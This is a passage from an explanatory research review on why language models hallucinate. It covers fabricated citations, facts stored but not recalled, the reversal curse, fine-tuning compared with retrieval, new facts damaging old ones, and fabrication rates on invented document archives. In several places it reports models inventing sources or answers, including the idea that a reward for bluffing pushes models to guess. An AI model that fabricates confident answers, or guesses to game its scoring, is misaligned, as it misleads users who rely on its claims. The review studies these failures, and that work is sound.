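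Part of that rise occurred because models cited sources more often after post-training (the training that turns a base model into a chatbot). Only 5.3% of one base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76% for its finished version. Naboulsi had predicted before the experiment that if a reward for bluffing drives fabrication, fabrication would grow fastest for obscure sources, where the incentive to bluff is strongest, but it grew about as fast for well-known ones. The wording of the prompt had a clearer effect. When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, fabrication in the post-trained models rose from 34% to 74%, and asking for a longer answer did not have as large an effect. Naboulsi calls the incentive explanation possible but unproven, since instruction-following could produce the same results. Settling the question would require an experiment that changes the reward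 during training.

### Stored but not recalled

The singleton bound concerns facts a model had no chance to learn. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked how many of current models' errors come from missing facts. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and used an automated pipeline to write ten questions about each. They then tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with and without "thinking", the intermediate text a model generates before its answer. Each model answered every question eight times in each mode, which produced about 4.5 million responses.

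To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original Wikipedia text up to just before the answer, typically about 100 words. In one task the model had to continue the text, and in the other it had to answer a direct question that replaced the last sentence. The researchers counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable responses were correct on either task. They turned off thinking to make it harder for the model to reason its way to the answer.

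To count as knowing a fact, the model had to answer four questions about it without the Wikipedia text and get each one right more than half the time. Two questions followed the direction of the original text, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig. The other two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The combined results put each fact into one of five profiles.

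| Profile | Stored | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 25–33%. With thinking, they recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, and still failed to recall 11–12% of facts. When a model had not stored a fact, thinking produced the right answer only 5–20% of the time. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. The facts involve a single step, so there is little to reason out.

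In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that models had not stored fell from 85% in the smallest model (1 billion weights) to 23% in the largest (27 billion). Recall failures made up a growing share of errors as models got larger. They accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors and an even higher share for stronger models.

The difference between storing a fact and recalling it is clearest for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-visited and least-visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking raised recall by about 20 points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones.

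This doesn't refute the singleton bound, because a fact from a rarely visited page, which this study counts as rare, may still appear many times in the training text. Facts about private individuals, small companies or local events are much more likely to be missing from the weights, and Calderon and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend beyond Wikipedia.

Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question kept the original direction and 74% when it was reversed. Thinking narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. But in multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder than the others for any model. The models could pick the right name from a list even when they could not produce it.

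None of these percentages is a hallucination rate. A model that answers three of the four questions perfectly but gets the fourth right only half the time does not count as "knowing" the fact, even though most of its answers are correct. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on just one of two tasks. Using a stricter standard for knowing than for storage makes the gap between them wider than it would be under a single standard.

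### Does finishing the passage prove storage?

The finding that models store 95–98% of facts depends on the completion test, which a model might pass without having stored the fact. A hundred words about a band narrow down the possible cities, venues and years, and a strong model could infer the rest from other things it has learned. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing answers that the preceding text does not contain and that a reader couldn't guess. But an AI model did most of the filtering, and a stronger model may be able to guess an answer that the filtering model judged unguessable.

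The smallest Gemma failed on 85% of the facts when given the same passages, so the passages don't simply give the answers away. But small models are also worse at inference, so large models may still infer some of the answers. A stricter check would use similar passages about events after a model's training ended. The model could complete those correctly only by inference, so the share it got right would show how much to subtract from the 95–98%.

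The model may have memorised the sentence only as a sequence of words, without learning anything it can use to answer questions. Work by Elhelo and colleagues on facts that a model can produce in one format but not another gives this idea some support. If so, "recall failure" is a slightly misleading name, because the model never stored the fact in a form that the question could draw on. The multiple-choice results are evidence against this as a full explanation, since a model that had only memorised a word sequence should have done worse on the reversed versions. For a user, the distinction matters less than the fact that the right prompt can bring out an answer that a plain question does not.

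In the completion test, models often gave the correct answer when the prompt included a Wikipedia passage and failed without it, even though the passage did not contain the answer. Text in a prompt can apparently help a model recall stored knowledge without supplying the answer, which complicates the contrast between stored and supplied knowledge.

### Wrong answers despite knowledge

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, separated missing facts from recall failures in three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They asked each model trivia questions directly, several times each. If a model consistently got a question wrong, they classed its errors as a lack of knowledge. If it was consistently right, they asked again using differently worded but harmless prompts, and classed any wrong answers as hallucinations despite knowledge.

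A test of these labels used steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. Steering adds no facts, so it should only help when the model already has the right answer in its weights. It reduced hallucinations despite knowledge by as much as 22%, and hallucinations from missing knowledge by less than 8%. This difference supports the labels, although most errors of both kinds remained.

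Models sometimes hallucinated with high certainty even though they knew the right answer. Using measures such as the probability the model gave to its wrong answer, Simhi and colleagues found such cases at rates of 9% to 43%, in both base models and chatbots. This is a problem for OpenAI's proposed penalty, because a model that is 95% sure of a wrong answer will still give it when the threshold is 75%. Methods that reduce hallucination by detecting low confidence also failed disproportionately on these cases, even when their average results were good. The three models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so the rates may not hold for frontier models.

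Calderon and colleagues mention interference from later training on new facts as one possible reason why a model loses access to knowledge from pretraining.

### Obscure facts and invented ones

In an experiment separate from their main benchmark, Fan and colleagues found that models guessed less about things that don't exist than about real but obscure ones. This suggests that models don't guess whenever they lack an answer, because then they would guess most about things that don't exist. The experiment used 350 short questions in seven groups of 50. Two groups covered art and two covered research. In each pair, one group asked about invented artworks or paper titles, and the other used the same question templates to ask about real but obscure ones, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The other three groups covered extremely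 obscure or invented facts in geography, history and science.

In both art and research, models tended to abstain on the invented items and hallucinate on the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that invented titles leave no consistent trace in the training text, while obscure real ones often leave a small trace. By OpenAI's scoring argument, that trace makes a guess worthwhile, even though the guess is unreliable.

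The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly because it didn't measure how often the items appeared in training text or how the models had been rewarded. Naboulsi's results also fit it only partly, since post-training in those smaller open models raised fabrication for nonexistent works as well as for obscure ones, though more slowly than for well-known ones. It may be that only stronger models can recognise that something doesn't exist, or that recognising this depends on the form of the question. Fan and colleagues got far more abstentions with short questions than with requests for long answers.

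GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with thinking than without, especially on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less with it.

People often test a chatbot by asking about a made-up person or book. The experiment suggests that getting "I don't know" in reply is a poor guide to how the model will handle a real but obscure one.

### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activations carry information about whether it can answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found circuits (small groups of connected components) for recognising familiar people, places and things, and traced some hallucinations to these circuits misfiring. Such a misfire would fit the results for obscure items, because a name could be familiar enough to trigger recognition even when the model can't recall the requested fact.

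Nguyen and colleagues looked at the choice between answering and abstaining just before a model produces its first word. At that point, every token has a score, which determines its probability. They sorted the tokens into those that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Don't know", and all the rest. They then calculated

Δ = highest score of an answering token − highest score of an abstaining token

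When Δ is zero or more, the model tends to answer. Across ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of Δ matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

The margin Δ also helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a randomly chosen pair with one of each, Δ was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even so, models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-weight Qwen model to 41% for the 4-billion-weight Gemma.

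To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention unit and other main processing block, and trained the gates to widen the margin between answerable and unanswerable questions. They then pushed all the gates open or shut and noted which ones resisted. In the median model, only about 5% of components mattered. Those that promote answering act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to overcome the tendency to answer. Amplifying the answering components tenfold nearly eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but amplifying the abstaining components a thousandfold barely reduced unsupported answers.

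A small classifier that read the activations of these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model's own margin at deciding whether to answer or abstain, and it cut unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The activations therefore contained usable information about answerability that the models' answers did not reflect. Nguyen and colleagues describe this kind of hallucination as a failure of control rather than knowledge.

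Only one of the three question sets tests answers from memory. The other two supply a text in the prompt and test whether the model abstains when the text lacks the answer. The questions in the closed-book set have no definitive answer. A question about an obscure painter's birthplace does have one, and a model that has not learned it may have a much weaker internal signal to abstain.

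## The same facts taught by training and placed in the prompt

Tests on Wikipedia facts can't show how often, or in what wording, each fact appeared in a model's training data. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing facts, which no model can have seen before the experiment. They can then add the facts either to the weights, through fine-tuning, or to the prompt, and ask the same questions in both cases.

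### An invented composer

Suppose a researcher makes up a composer, Marit Oskelund, and writes three statements:

- Marit Oskelund composed the opera *The Salt Clock*.
- Marit Oskelund teaches at the Brenna Conservatory.
- Everyone who teaches at the Brenna Conservatory plays the cello.

The researcher trains one copy of a model on the statements until it can complete them, and gives another copy the statements only in its prompt. Both copies then answer the same three questions. "Which opera did Oskelund compose?" follows the order of the training sentence, and "Who composed *The Salt Clock*?" reverses it. "Which instrument does Oskelund play?" requires a simple inference from the two statements about the conservatory.

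A capable model usually gets all three right when the statements are in its prompt. When it has been trained on the statements instead, the same model normally names the opera correctly, often fails to name the composer, and has mixed success with the instrument. Naming the wrong composer is a hallucination, even though every statement in its training was true.

### The reversal curse

Lukas Berglund and colleagues called this failure the reversal curse in a 2024 conference paper. In the usual example, which *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) repeats, models trained on the fact that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer often failed to identify Pfeiffer's son.

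*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the curse through a relation and its proper inverse, such as "mother of" and "child of". The shorter description, that a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A", can mislead because swapping A and B isn't always valid. "All dogs are mammals" does not imply that all mammals are dogs, so a model that doesn't make that inference has made no mistake.

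A theorem in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) shows how the failure can arise. In a simplified model that keeps its facts in one matrix of weights, forward facts and reverse facts occupy different blocks. Training on forward statements alone fills the forward block and leaves the reverse block at zero. For a reversed question, then,

score of the right answer − score of any wrong answer = 0

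so the model has no reason to choose Oskelund over any other name. The prompt avoids the problem because attention can link the opera to the name beside it in either direction.

The reversal curse was much weaker for the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, perhaps because ordinary text often states such facts in both directions, whereas an experimenter can make sure that the training data states them in only one.

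### The controlled comparison

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the documents in its prompt. For the largest sets, they put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the documents overlapped and very long prompts confused the model. Of several candidate answers, they counted the one the model gave the highest probability as its choice.

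The first experiment used Berglund's dataset of fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of *A Journey Through Time*. In the training data, some celebrities' names always came before their descriptions, while others appeared in both orders in separate examples. The model had to pick which of four names matched a description of someone from the name-first group. It was almost always right when the dataset was in its prompt, but after fine-tuning on the dataset instead, its accuracy was near zero, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

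The accuracy was too low to be explained by random guessing. During training, only names from the both-orders group had followed a description, so the fine-tuned model learned to favour those names in that position, regardless of what the description said. Part of the gap is therefore due to the design of the dataset.

A follow-up study, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026), removed this bias by also training the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce names at random from the full list of 120, so that every name was a possible output. The model now had to write the name itself instead of choosing from four options. Ordinary fine-tuning still failed on the reversed questions, and allowing up to 16 attempts did not help. Putting the data in the prompt again worked best.

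The gap between the prompted and fine-tuned models was smaller on Lampinen and colleagues' other tests than on the celebrity test. One used 100 comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples with different opening words. The prompted model was better at reversing these comparisons. Another test used 69 pairs of statements like "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The fine-tuned model drew the right conclusion more often than chance, but the prompted model did much better. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may partly succeed here through word association, which happens to give the right answer for some forms of argument but fails for most others.

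Their largest test had 110 categories of animals and objects, with real-world relations but nonsense words in place of the real ones. They wrote 2,200 short encyclopedia-style documents about these categories. Putting the facts in the prompt worked moderately better than fine-tuning overall, but barely better on categories for which the training text gave a single fact. Fine-tuning alone also produced some correct reversals. A model reversing "birds include eagles" can get help from a related sentence, such as "eagles have wings", because wings suggest birds.

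Putting facts in the prompt helps only as far as the model can find and combine them. On some of these tests, including the two-step inferences, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also greatly reduced the larger model's accuracy with the data in its prompt.

### Training on the consequences

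Lampinen and colleagues narrowed the gap by having a model write out what the documents imply and adding this to the training data. In one version, the model rephrased and reversed single sentences. In another, it read the whole dataset and listed what followed from each document combined with the rest. Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset brought accuracy on the celebrities close to the prompted model's, and it did better than prompting on many of the other tests.

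For the invented composer, this method would add sentences such as "*The Salt Clock* is by Marit Oskelund" and "Marit Oskelund plays the cello" to the training text. The fine-tuned model then has much less to infer, because that text contains the answers to the harder questions.

The model may have learned to reverse facts, or it may just have learned more sentences. To test this, Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned the model on two separate sets of invented facts, adding written-out consequences for only one set. The model did better than after plain fine-tuning only on the set with added consequences.

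Training the model to "think" before answering, with rewards for correct answers, worked better. It helped on both sets of facts, and on two-step inferences the model did almost as well as it did with all the facts in the prompt. Pure reversals remained much harder. In one successful case, the model had to name a free-diver from a description. It went through the people it remembered, recalled a description of each, and compared it with the one in the question. This method lets the model recall facts in the direction it was taught, from name to description, but the model must think of the right name and recall the descriptions correctly, which it often failed to do.

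Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, obtained similar results with 75 invented news items and 375 multiple-choice questions. One item reports that Andres Patel has run 100 metres in 9.50 seconds, and a question asks who is the fastest man over 100 metres. The wrong options usually include one a model would be likely to choose without the news, in this case Usain Bolt. Open Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion weights answered well with the news in the prompt and poorly after plain fine-tuning on it. The smallest models struggled even with the news in the prompt.

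The best remedy was to have the model write questions about each news item, answer them with the item in its prompt, and then train on the questions and answers alone. For larger models, this nearly closed the gap in mathematics and coding but closed less of it in the other subjects. When Park and colleagues left the news item at the start of each training example, the models learned almost nothing from the questions that followed. They argue that the item makes the answers easy to predict, so training has little error to correct and barely changes the weights. A textbook that states a definition and then applies it could cause the same problem.

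Training a model on the news also sometimes made it worse at answering questions when the news was in its prompt, although longer training often restored that ability.

### Fine-tuning against retrieval on recent events

Experiments with invented facts are easier to control, but a company choosing between fine-tuning and retrieval usually has real documents. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on Wikipedia's accounts of events in 2024, which were too recent to be in the models' training data. AI models wrote more than 10,000 four-option questions that required combining facts.

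| Model | No new information | Fine-tuned on the articles | Retrieval | Fine-tuned on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama2-7B-Instruct | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Fine-tuning on the articles raised accuracy by only 4 to 7 points, while retrieval more than doubled it. The gain from fine-tuning may have been small because Yang and colleagues limited training sequences to 300 tokens, although they had split the articles into chunks of 1,000. If the limit applied to those chunks, training left out more than half of the text.

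The last column, where training does better, is the least fair comparison in the table. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, both from the same passages. A model could therefore learn some of the tested facts in question form, and also learn how AI-written right answers differ from wrong ones. Training on questions about half of the events and testing on the other half would show how much of the gain came from familiarity with the test.

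*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) avoids this problem by using the same revised documents for retrieval and for continued pretraining. Retrieval beat the best stage of training in all three models (one OLMo and two Llama), and the margin was larger when the search was restricted to the most relevant documents.

None of these five comparisons gives a hallucination rate.

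| Comparison | What it scores | Were exposure and wording matched? |
|---|---|---|
| Lampinen and colleagues | Choice among candidate answers | Same documents, but training repeated them; added paraphrases and inferences went only into training |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | Exact names, and lists of valid answers | Same documents; training repeated them, and the thinking model had extra practice |
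| Park and colleagues | Multiple choice | No; the prompt showed an item once, and the best method generated 1,024 training conversations per item |
| Yang and colleagues | Multiple choice | No; retrieval supplied four passages, and training made 20 passes over articles or questions |
| *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* | Recall of facts | Same documents, but training repeated them |

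A model that must choose among fixed options can't abstain, so its errors show that it lacks the fact but not whether it would have made one up. The lists in Chaudhry and colleagues' tests come closest to measuring fabrication because the score falls when the model adds a false item, but it also falls when the model leaves out a true one.

The difference in exposure mostly favours training, because a fine-tuned model saw the facts many times and a prompted model saw them only once. The prompted model still usually did better, so more repetition can't explain its advantage.

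### A fact learned in only one wording

Some facts that a model seems not to have learned during fine-tuning are nevertheless stored in its weights. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) showed this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* by training two models identically on new facts and varying only their earlier training. They mainly used Pythia-410M, a small open model, and the capitals of made-up countries.

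In the first stage, one model trained on 1,000 capitals written as plain statements ("The capital of A is B"). The other trained on the same statements and on four other forms, including questions and short entries like "Capital of A: B". In the second stage, both models trained on 1,000 new capitals, written only as statements. Jang and colleagues then asked for the new capitals in several ways.

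| How the request ends | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "X capital:" | 0.0% | 22.7% |

The second stage was the same for both models, including the number and wording of exposures, so the difference must come from the first stage. Training four times as much on the new facts did not raise the 0.0%. The first stage helped even when it paired every country with the wrong capital (63.9% on the "- Capital of X:" form) or taught currencies instead (90.0%). The models had apparently learned a way of answering that they could later apply to new facts.

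Jang and colleagues traced the effect to the model's internal state just before the answer. When they asked for a capital in the form that always failed, but replaced this state with the one produced by "The capital of X is", accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. They also trained the model on the same sentences as before while shifting its internal state towards the one that another form of request produces. After this training, the model's accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3% instead of 2.4%, without further intervention.

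These are recall failures. The study didn't test the models with the facts in the prompt. It also scored only whether the right capital appeared, so it can't show how many of the failures were false capitals. The models were small, and larger ones trained on many kinds of questions should be less sensitive to the form of the question. A 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model scored 60.3% on the "- Capital of X:" form without any help.

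### How new facts damage old ones

Unlike adding a document to the prompt, fine-tuning on new facts can make a model give wrong answers to questions it used to get right.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues were the first to measure this in a controlled way, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). To check what Google's PaLM 2 model already knew, they collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts. A fact counted as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, and as highly known if the model's most likely answer was right with every prompt. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions about other facts. Because the model always had to answer without any supplied text, they treated lower accuracy as a sign of more hallucination.

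The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and the harm came when it learned them. This was clearest in a model fine-tuned only on unknown facts. It answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly when training stopped at its best point, but 55.8% when training continued until it had learned every example. A model trained for equally long on highly known facts answered 98.4% correctly.

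A simple formula fits the results across all the mixtures:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples known and learned) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learned)

If the model already knows half of the fine-tuning set, learning the other half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 percentage points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were not in the fine-tuning data, so learning where places are could affect answers about who founded a company.

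Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open Qwen and Llama models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned the models on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested them on other highly known facts. In the smaller Qwen model, accuracy on the test facts first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%, so the drop came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning alone.

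They count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. They note that the old fact may still be in the weights, and that fine-tuning may have damaged only the model's ability to retrieve it.

### Where the damage occurs

A language model alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately and hold much of the model's factual knowledge. When Kaplan and colleagues changed only the feed-forward layers, the model learned 94% of the new facts and its accuracy on the old facts dropped to 78%, as in ordinary fine-tuning. When they changed only the attention layers, it learned 1% of the new facts and still got 93% of the old ones right.

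This is another reason to doubt the retrieval comparison by Yang and colleagues. They fine-tuned their models only through small additions to the attention layers, so training on articles may have had little chance of storing the events.

Zucchet and colleagues had found the same pattern in small models trained on biographies of invented people. When the researchers trained the models on new people, accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Further training on the original people did not cause this collapse. The attention patterns stayed almost the same, and a toy network with no attention reproduced the collapse, which suggests that it happens in the feed-forward layers.

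Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. Fine-tuning on unknown facts might teach a model the habit of answering when it doesn't know, which Gekhman and colleagues had thought likely. New facts might use up limited storage space, or they might interfere with old facts that the model represents in a similar way.

To separate these, they taught the smaller Qwen model the countries of invented places. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million city-like names, accuracy on known facts fell 39 points from its peak. With random labels, it never fell more than 4 points, however many facts the model learned. A storage limit should have caused about the same drop in both cases.

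With 10,000 new places, the damage rose steadily with how closely the untrained model's representation of the names resembled those of real cities.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

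A simple model of memory explains why similarity matters. Suppose the weights store each fact by linking a representation of the subject, its key, to an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece then changes the score of "Greece" for Milan by approximately

learning rate × effect on "Greece" × overlap between the keys of Bergadena and Milan

One such change is too small to matter, but thousands of them add up. The model gets Milan wrong once another country's score overtakes Italy's, so the safest facts are those whose correct answer originally scored well above the alternatives. For M new facts, the typical total disturbance grows with the square root of M × (average squared overlap). A hundred times as many facts with the same overlap would therefore disturb the old scores about ten times as much.

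The experiment is strong evidence for interference, but it doesn't fully rule out the habit explanation. A habit of guessing that the model learned from labels like "Loc_fcfb46ee" might not carry over to Milan, while one learned from "Bergadena" might.

### Confident answers about people never seen

A model can also be confidently wrong about a subject absent from its training data, even before any fine-tuning. If 800 birthplaces are equally common, a model with no information about a person should give each a probability of 1 in 800. The usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, would then be ln 800, or about 6.7. A model that gives most of the probability to one wrong city and only 1 in 10,000 to the right one has a loss of about 9.2.

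Zucchet and colleagues tested their models on people who were not in the training data and found losses above the know-nothing level. This overconfidence appeared at the same stage of training as the models' first knowledge of individuals. Learning to connect a name with a specific city apparently also led the models to give specific cities for names they had never seen.

This is closer to a measure of fabrication than accuracy is, because it shows how confident the model is in false answers. On average, the models were less confident about unknown people than about known ones, so their confidence still gave some indication of whether they knew a person. The main model had only 44 million weights and no way to abstain. The experiment therefore shows how confident fabrication can arise from learning facts, but it is weak evidence of how often current chatbots fabricate.

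### Remedies

The simplest remedies in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments are to stop training early or to remove facts the model doesn't already know from the fine-tuning data. Another is to train only the attention layers. All three suit a developer who wants to teach the model a format or style, but they don't help one who wants it to learn the new facts.

For that case, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation. They first fine-tune the model briefly on known facts and keep a frozen copy. They then train on known and unknown facts together, penalizing the model whenever its probabilities drift from the copy's. Accuracy on the old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new ones. Methods that limit changes to the weights were much less effective, ending at 78–84% on the old facts compared with 91% for self-distillation. Mixing old biographies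 into the new training data, as Zucchet and colleagues did, restored some of the lost accuracy but did not prevent the initial drop.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset for teaching models to follow instructions, in which facts appear only incidentally. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 85.2% and attention-only training raised it to 86.0%. An AI judge rated responses slightly better after self-distillation than after ordinary fine-tuning, and slightly worse after attention-only training.

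Gekhman and colleagues tested one more remedy, in the only experiment here that separates errors from abstentions. They replaced the answers to the unknown questions in the half-known, half-unknown set with "I don't know". After full training, the model answered 55.6% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As shares of all questions, that is about 34% correct, 21% wrong and 44% abstentions. The model trained on the real answers got 39% right and 61% wrong. Teaching the model to abstain on the unknown facts therefore cut wrong answers by about two thirds, but the model also gave 4 fewer correct answers per 100 questions.

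## Errors made when the prompt contains the answer

Models in those comparisons mostly answered better with the facts in their prompts than after training on them, but they still made mistakes. Tests on real documents can undercount these mistakes, because a model that misreads a page may still answer correctly from memory. *MemoReason* (2026) compared questions about factual documents with matching questions about fictitious ones. When the task was only to extract an answer from the document, all nine models did worse on the fictitious versions, six of them significantly so. Stored knowledge had apparently raised their scores on the factual ones. To prevent models from relying on memory, researchers invent the documents, or the whole world that the documents describe.

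### An archive with a known truth

Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, introduced RIKER, a test that generates documents from known answers. A program fills a database with invented landlords, tenants, sales agents, rents and dates, then uses templates to turn this data into leases, agents' field reports and staff evaluations. An agent who closes a lease appears under the same name in the other documents, as in a real company's files. Roig places the entire archive in the prompt. Because the data is invented, a model could only guess the answers without it. Roig scores the model's answers against the database, so the test needs no AI judge.

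RIKER measures misreading and inventing separately. Grounding is accuracy on questions that a single document answers, such as the monthly rent on a lease, or the lease's length when the document gives the start and end dates. Fabrication is the error rate on questions about things the archive does not contain. Some are about a nonexistent person with a plausible name that the program did not use, and others are about a missing detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The correct reply is "unknown" or "not applicable", and a model given the whole archive has enough information to work that out.

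The table shows error rates for six of the models, with grounding converted into the share of questions failed.

| Model | Failed to give an answer in the archive (32,000 / 128,000 / 200,000 tokens) | Invented an answer (32,000 / 128,000 / 200,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 6.4% / 5.2% / – | 0.0% / 7.9% / – |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 8.6% / 6.0% / 11.2% | 40.9% / 9.6% / 15.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.8% / 7.7% / 16.5% | 34.1% / 20.0% / 24.5% |
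| Mistral-Large-3 | 9.8% / 10.6% / 19.5% | 28.4% / 40.0% / 36.4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 13.4% / 16.6% / 24.5% | 28.4% / 47.1% / 48.9% |
| GLM-4.6 | 6.4% / 8.6% / 52.7% | 10.2% / 22.9% / 78.6% |

The failures in the middle column are not all hallucinations, because a model that wrongly replied "unknown" also failed.

The fabrication rates at 32,000 tokens are unreliable. Only about a tenth of the 110 questions at that length tested fabrication, so GLM-4.5's perfect score and Qwen3-Next's 40.9% each depend on about 11 questions, asked eight times. Roig also ran a larger test with four sets of 150 such questions, in which GLM-4.5 fabricated 2.1% of the time and Qwen3-Next 19.9%. (The paper gives the archive for this test as 128,000 tokens in one place and 32,000 in another. The total token count fits the shorter one.)

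### The best model's 1.19%

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, repeated the experiment with more questions and 35 open models, processing 172 billion tokens in all. The best model, GLM 4.5, still fabricated 1.19% of the time at 32,000 tokens.

The 1.19% figure covers only questions about things missing from the archive. When the archive did contain the answer, GLM 4.5 failed to give it 2.3% of the time. MiniMax M2.1 did best on those questions, with a failure rate of 1.8%. The 1.19% is also probably a little too low, because the measurements are noisy and Roig took each model's best result across several settings and types of hardware.

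Most models did far worse, with the median model fabricating about 25% of the time at 32,000 tokens and the worst 78%. Skill at reading the archive did not predict these rates. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B answered 91.5% and 90.2% of the single-document questions correctly, but GLM 4.5 Air fabricated 3.4% of the time and Llama 49.5%. Model size didn't predict the rates either, as the Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion weights fabricated more often than several much smaller models from other companies. Roig suspects that the models that rarely fabricated were specifically trained not to, though the study can't confirm this.

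Longer prompts usually made fabrication more common, but the size of the increase varied widely between models. GLM 4.5's rate rose from 1.19% to 3.19% at 128,000 tokens, while MiniMax M2's rose only from 6.6% to 7.2%. GLM 4.6's rate went from 7% at 32,000 tokens to 14% at 128,000 and 70% at 200,000. Roig reports that no model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens, but only 11 models were tested at that length, and they did not include the five with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens.

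Roig also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. Many developers set it to zero in the hope of more factual answers. Roig tried 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 on 90 combinations of model, prompt length and hardware. Zero gave the lowest fabrication rate in 47% of them, and one of the three higher temperatures did in the other 53%. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination, but if temperature made no difference, zero would have come first only about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore no reason to raise the temperature to reduce fabrication. A better reason to raise it is that some models got stuck repeating themselves at zero when prompts were very long. The choice of temperature usually changed a model's overall accuracy by less than 3 points, whereas accuracy differed between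 models by more than 70 points.

Roig tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the templates produce tidier documents than most companies have.

### Reading, remembering and predicting

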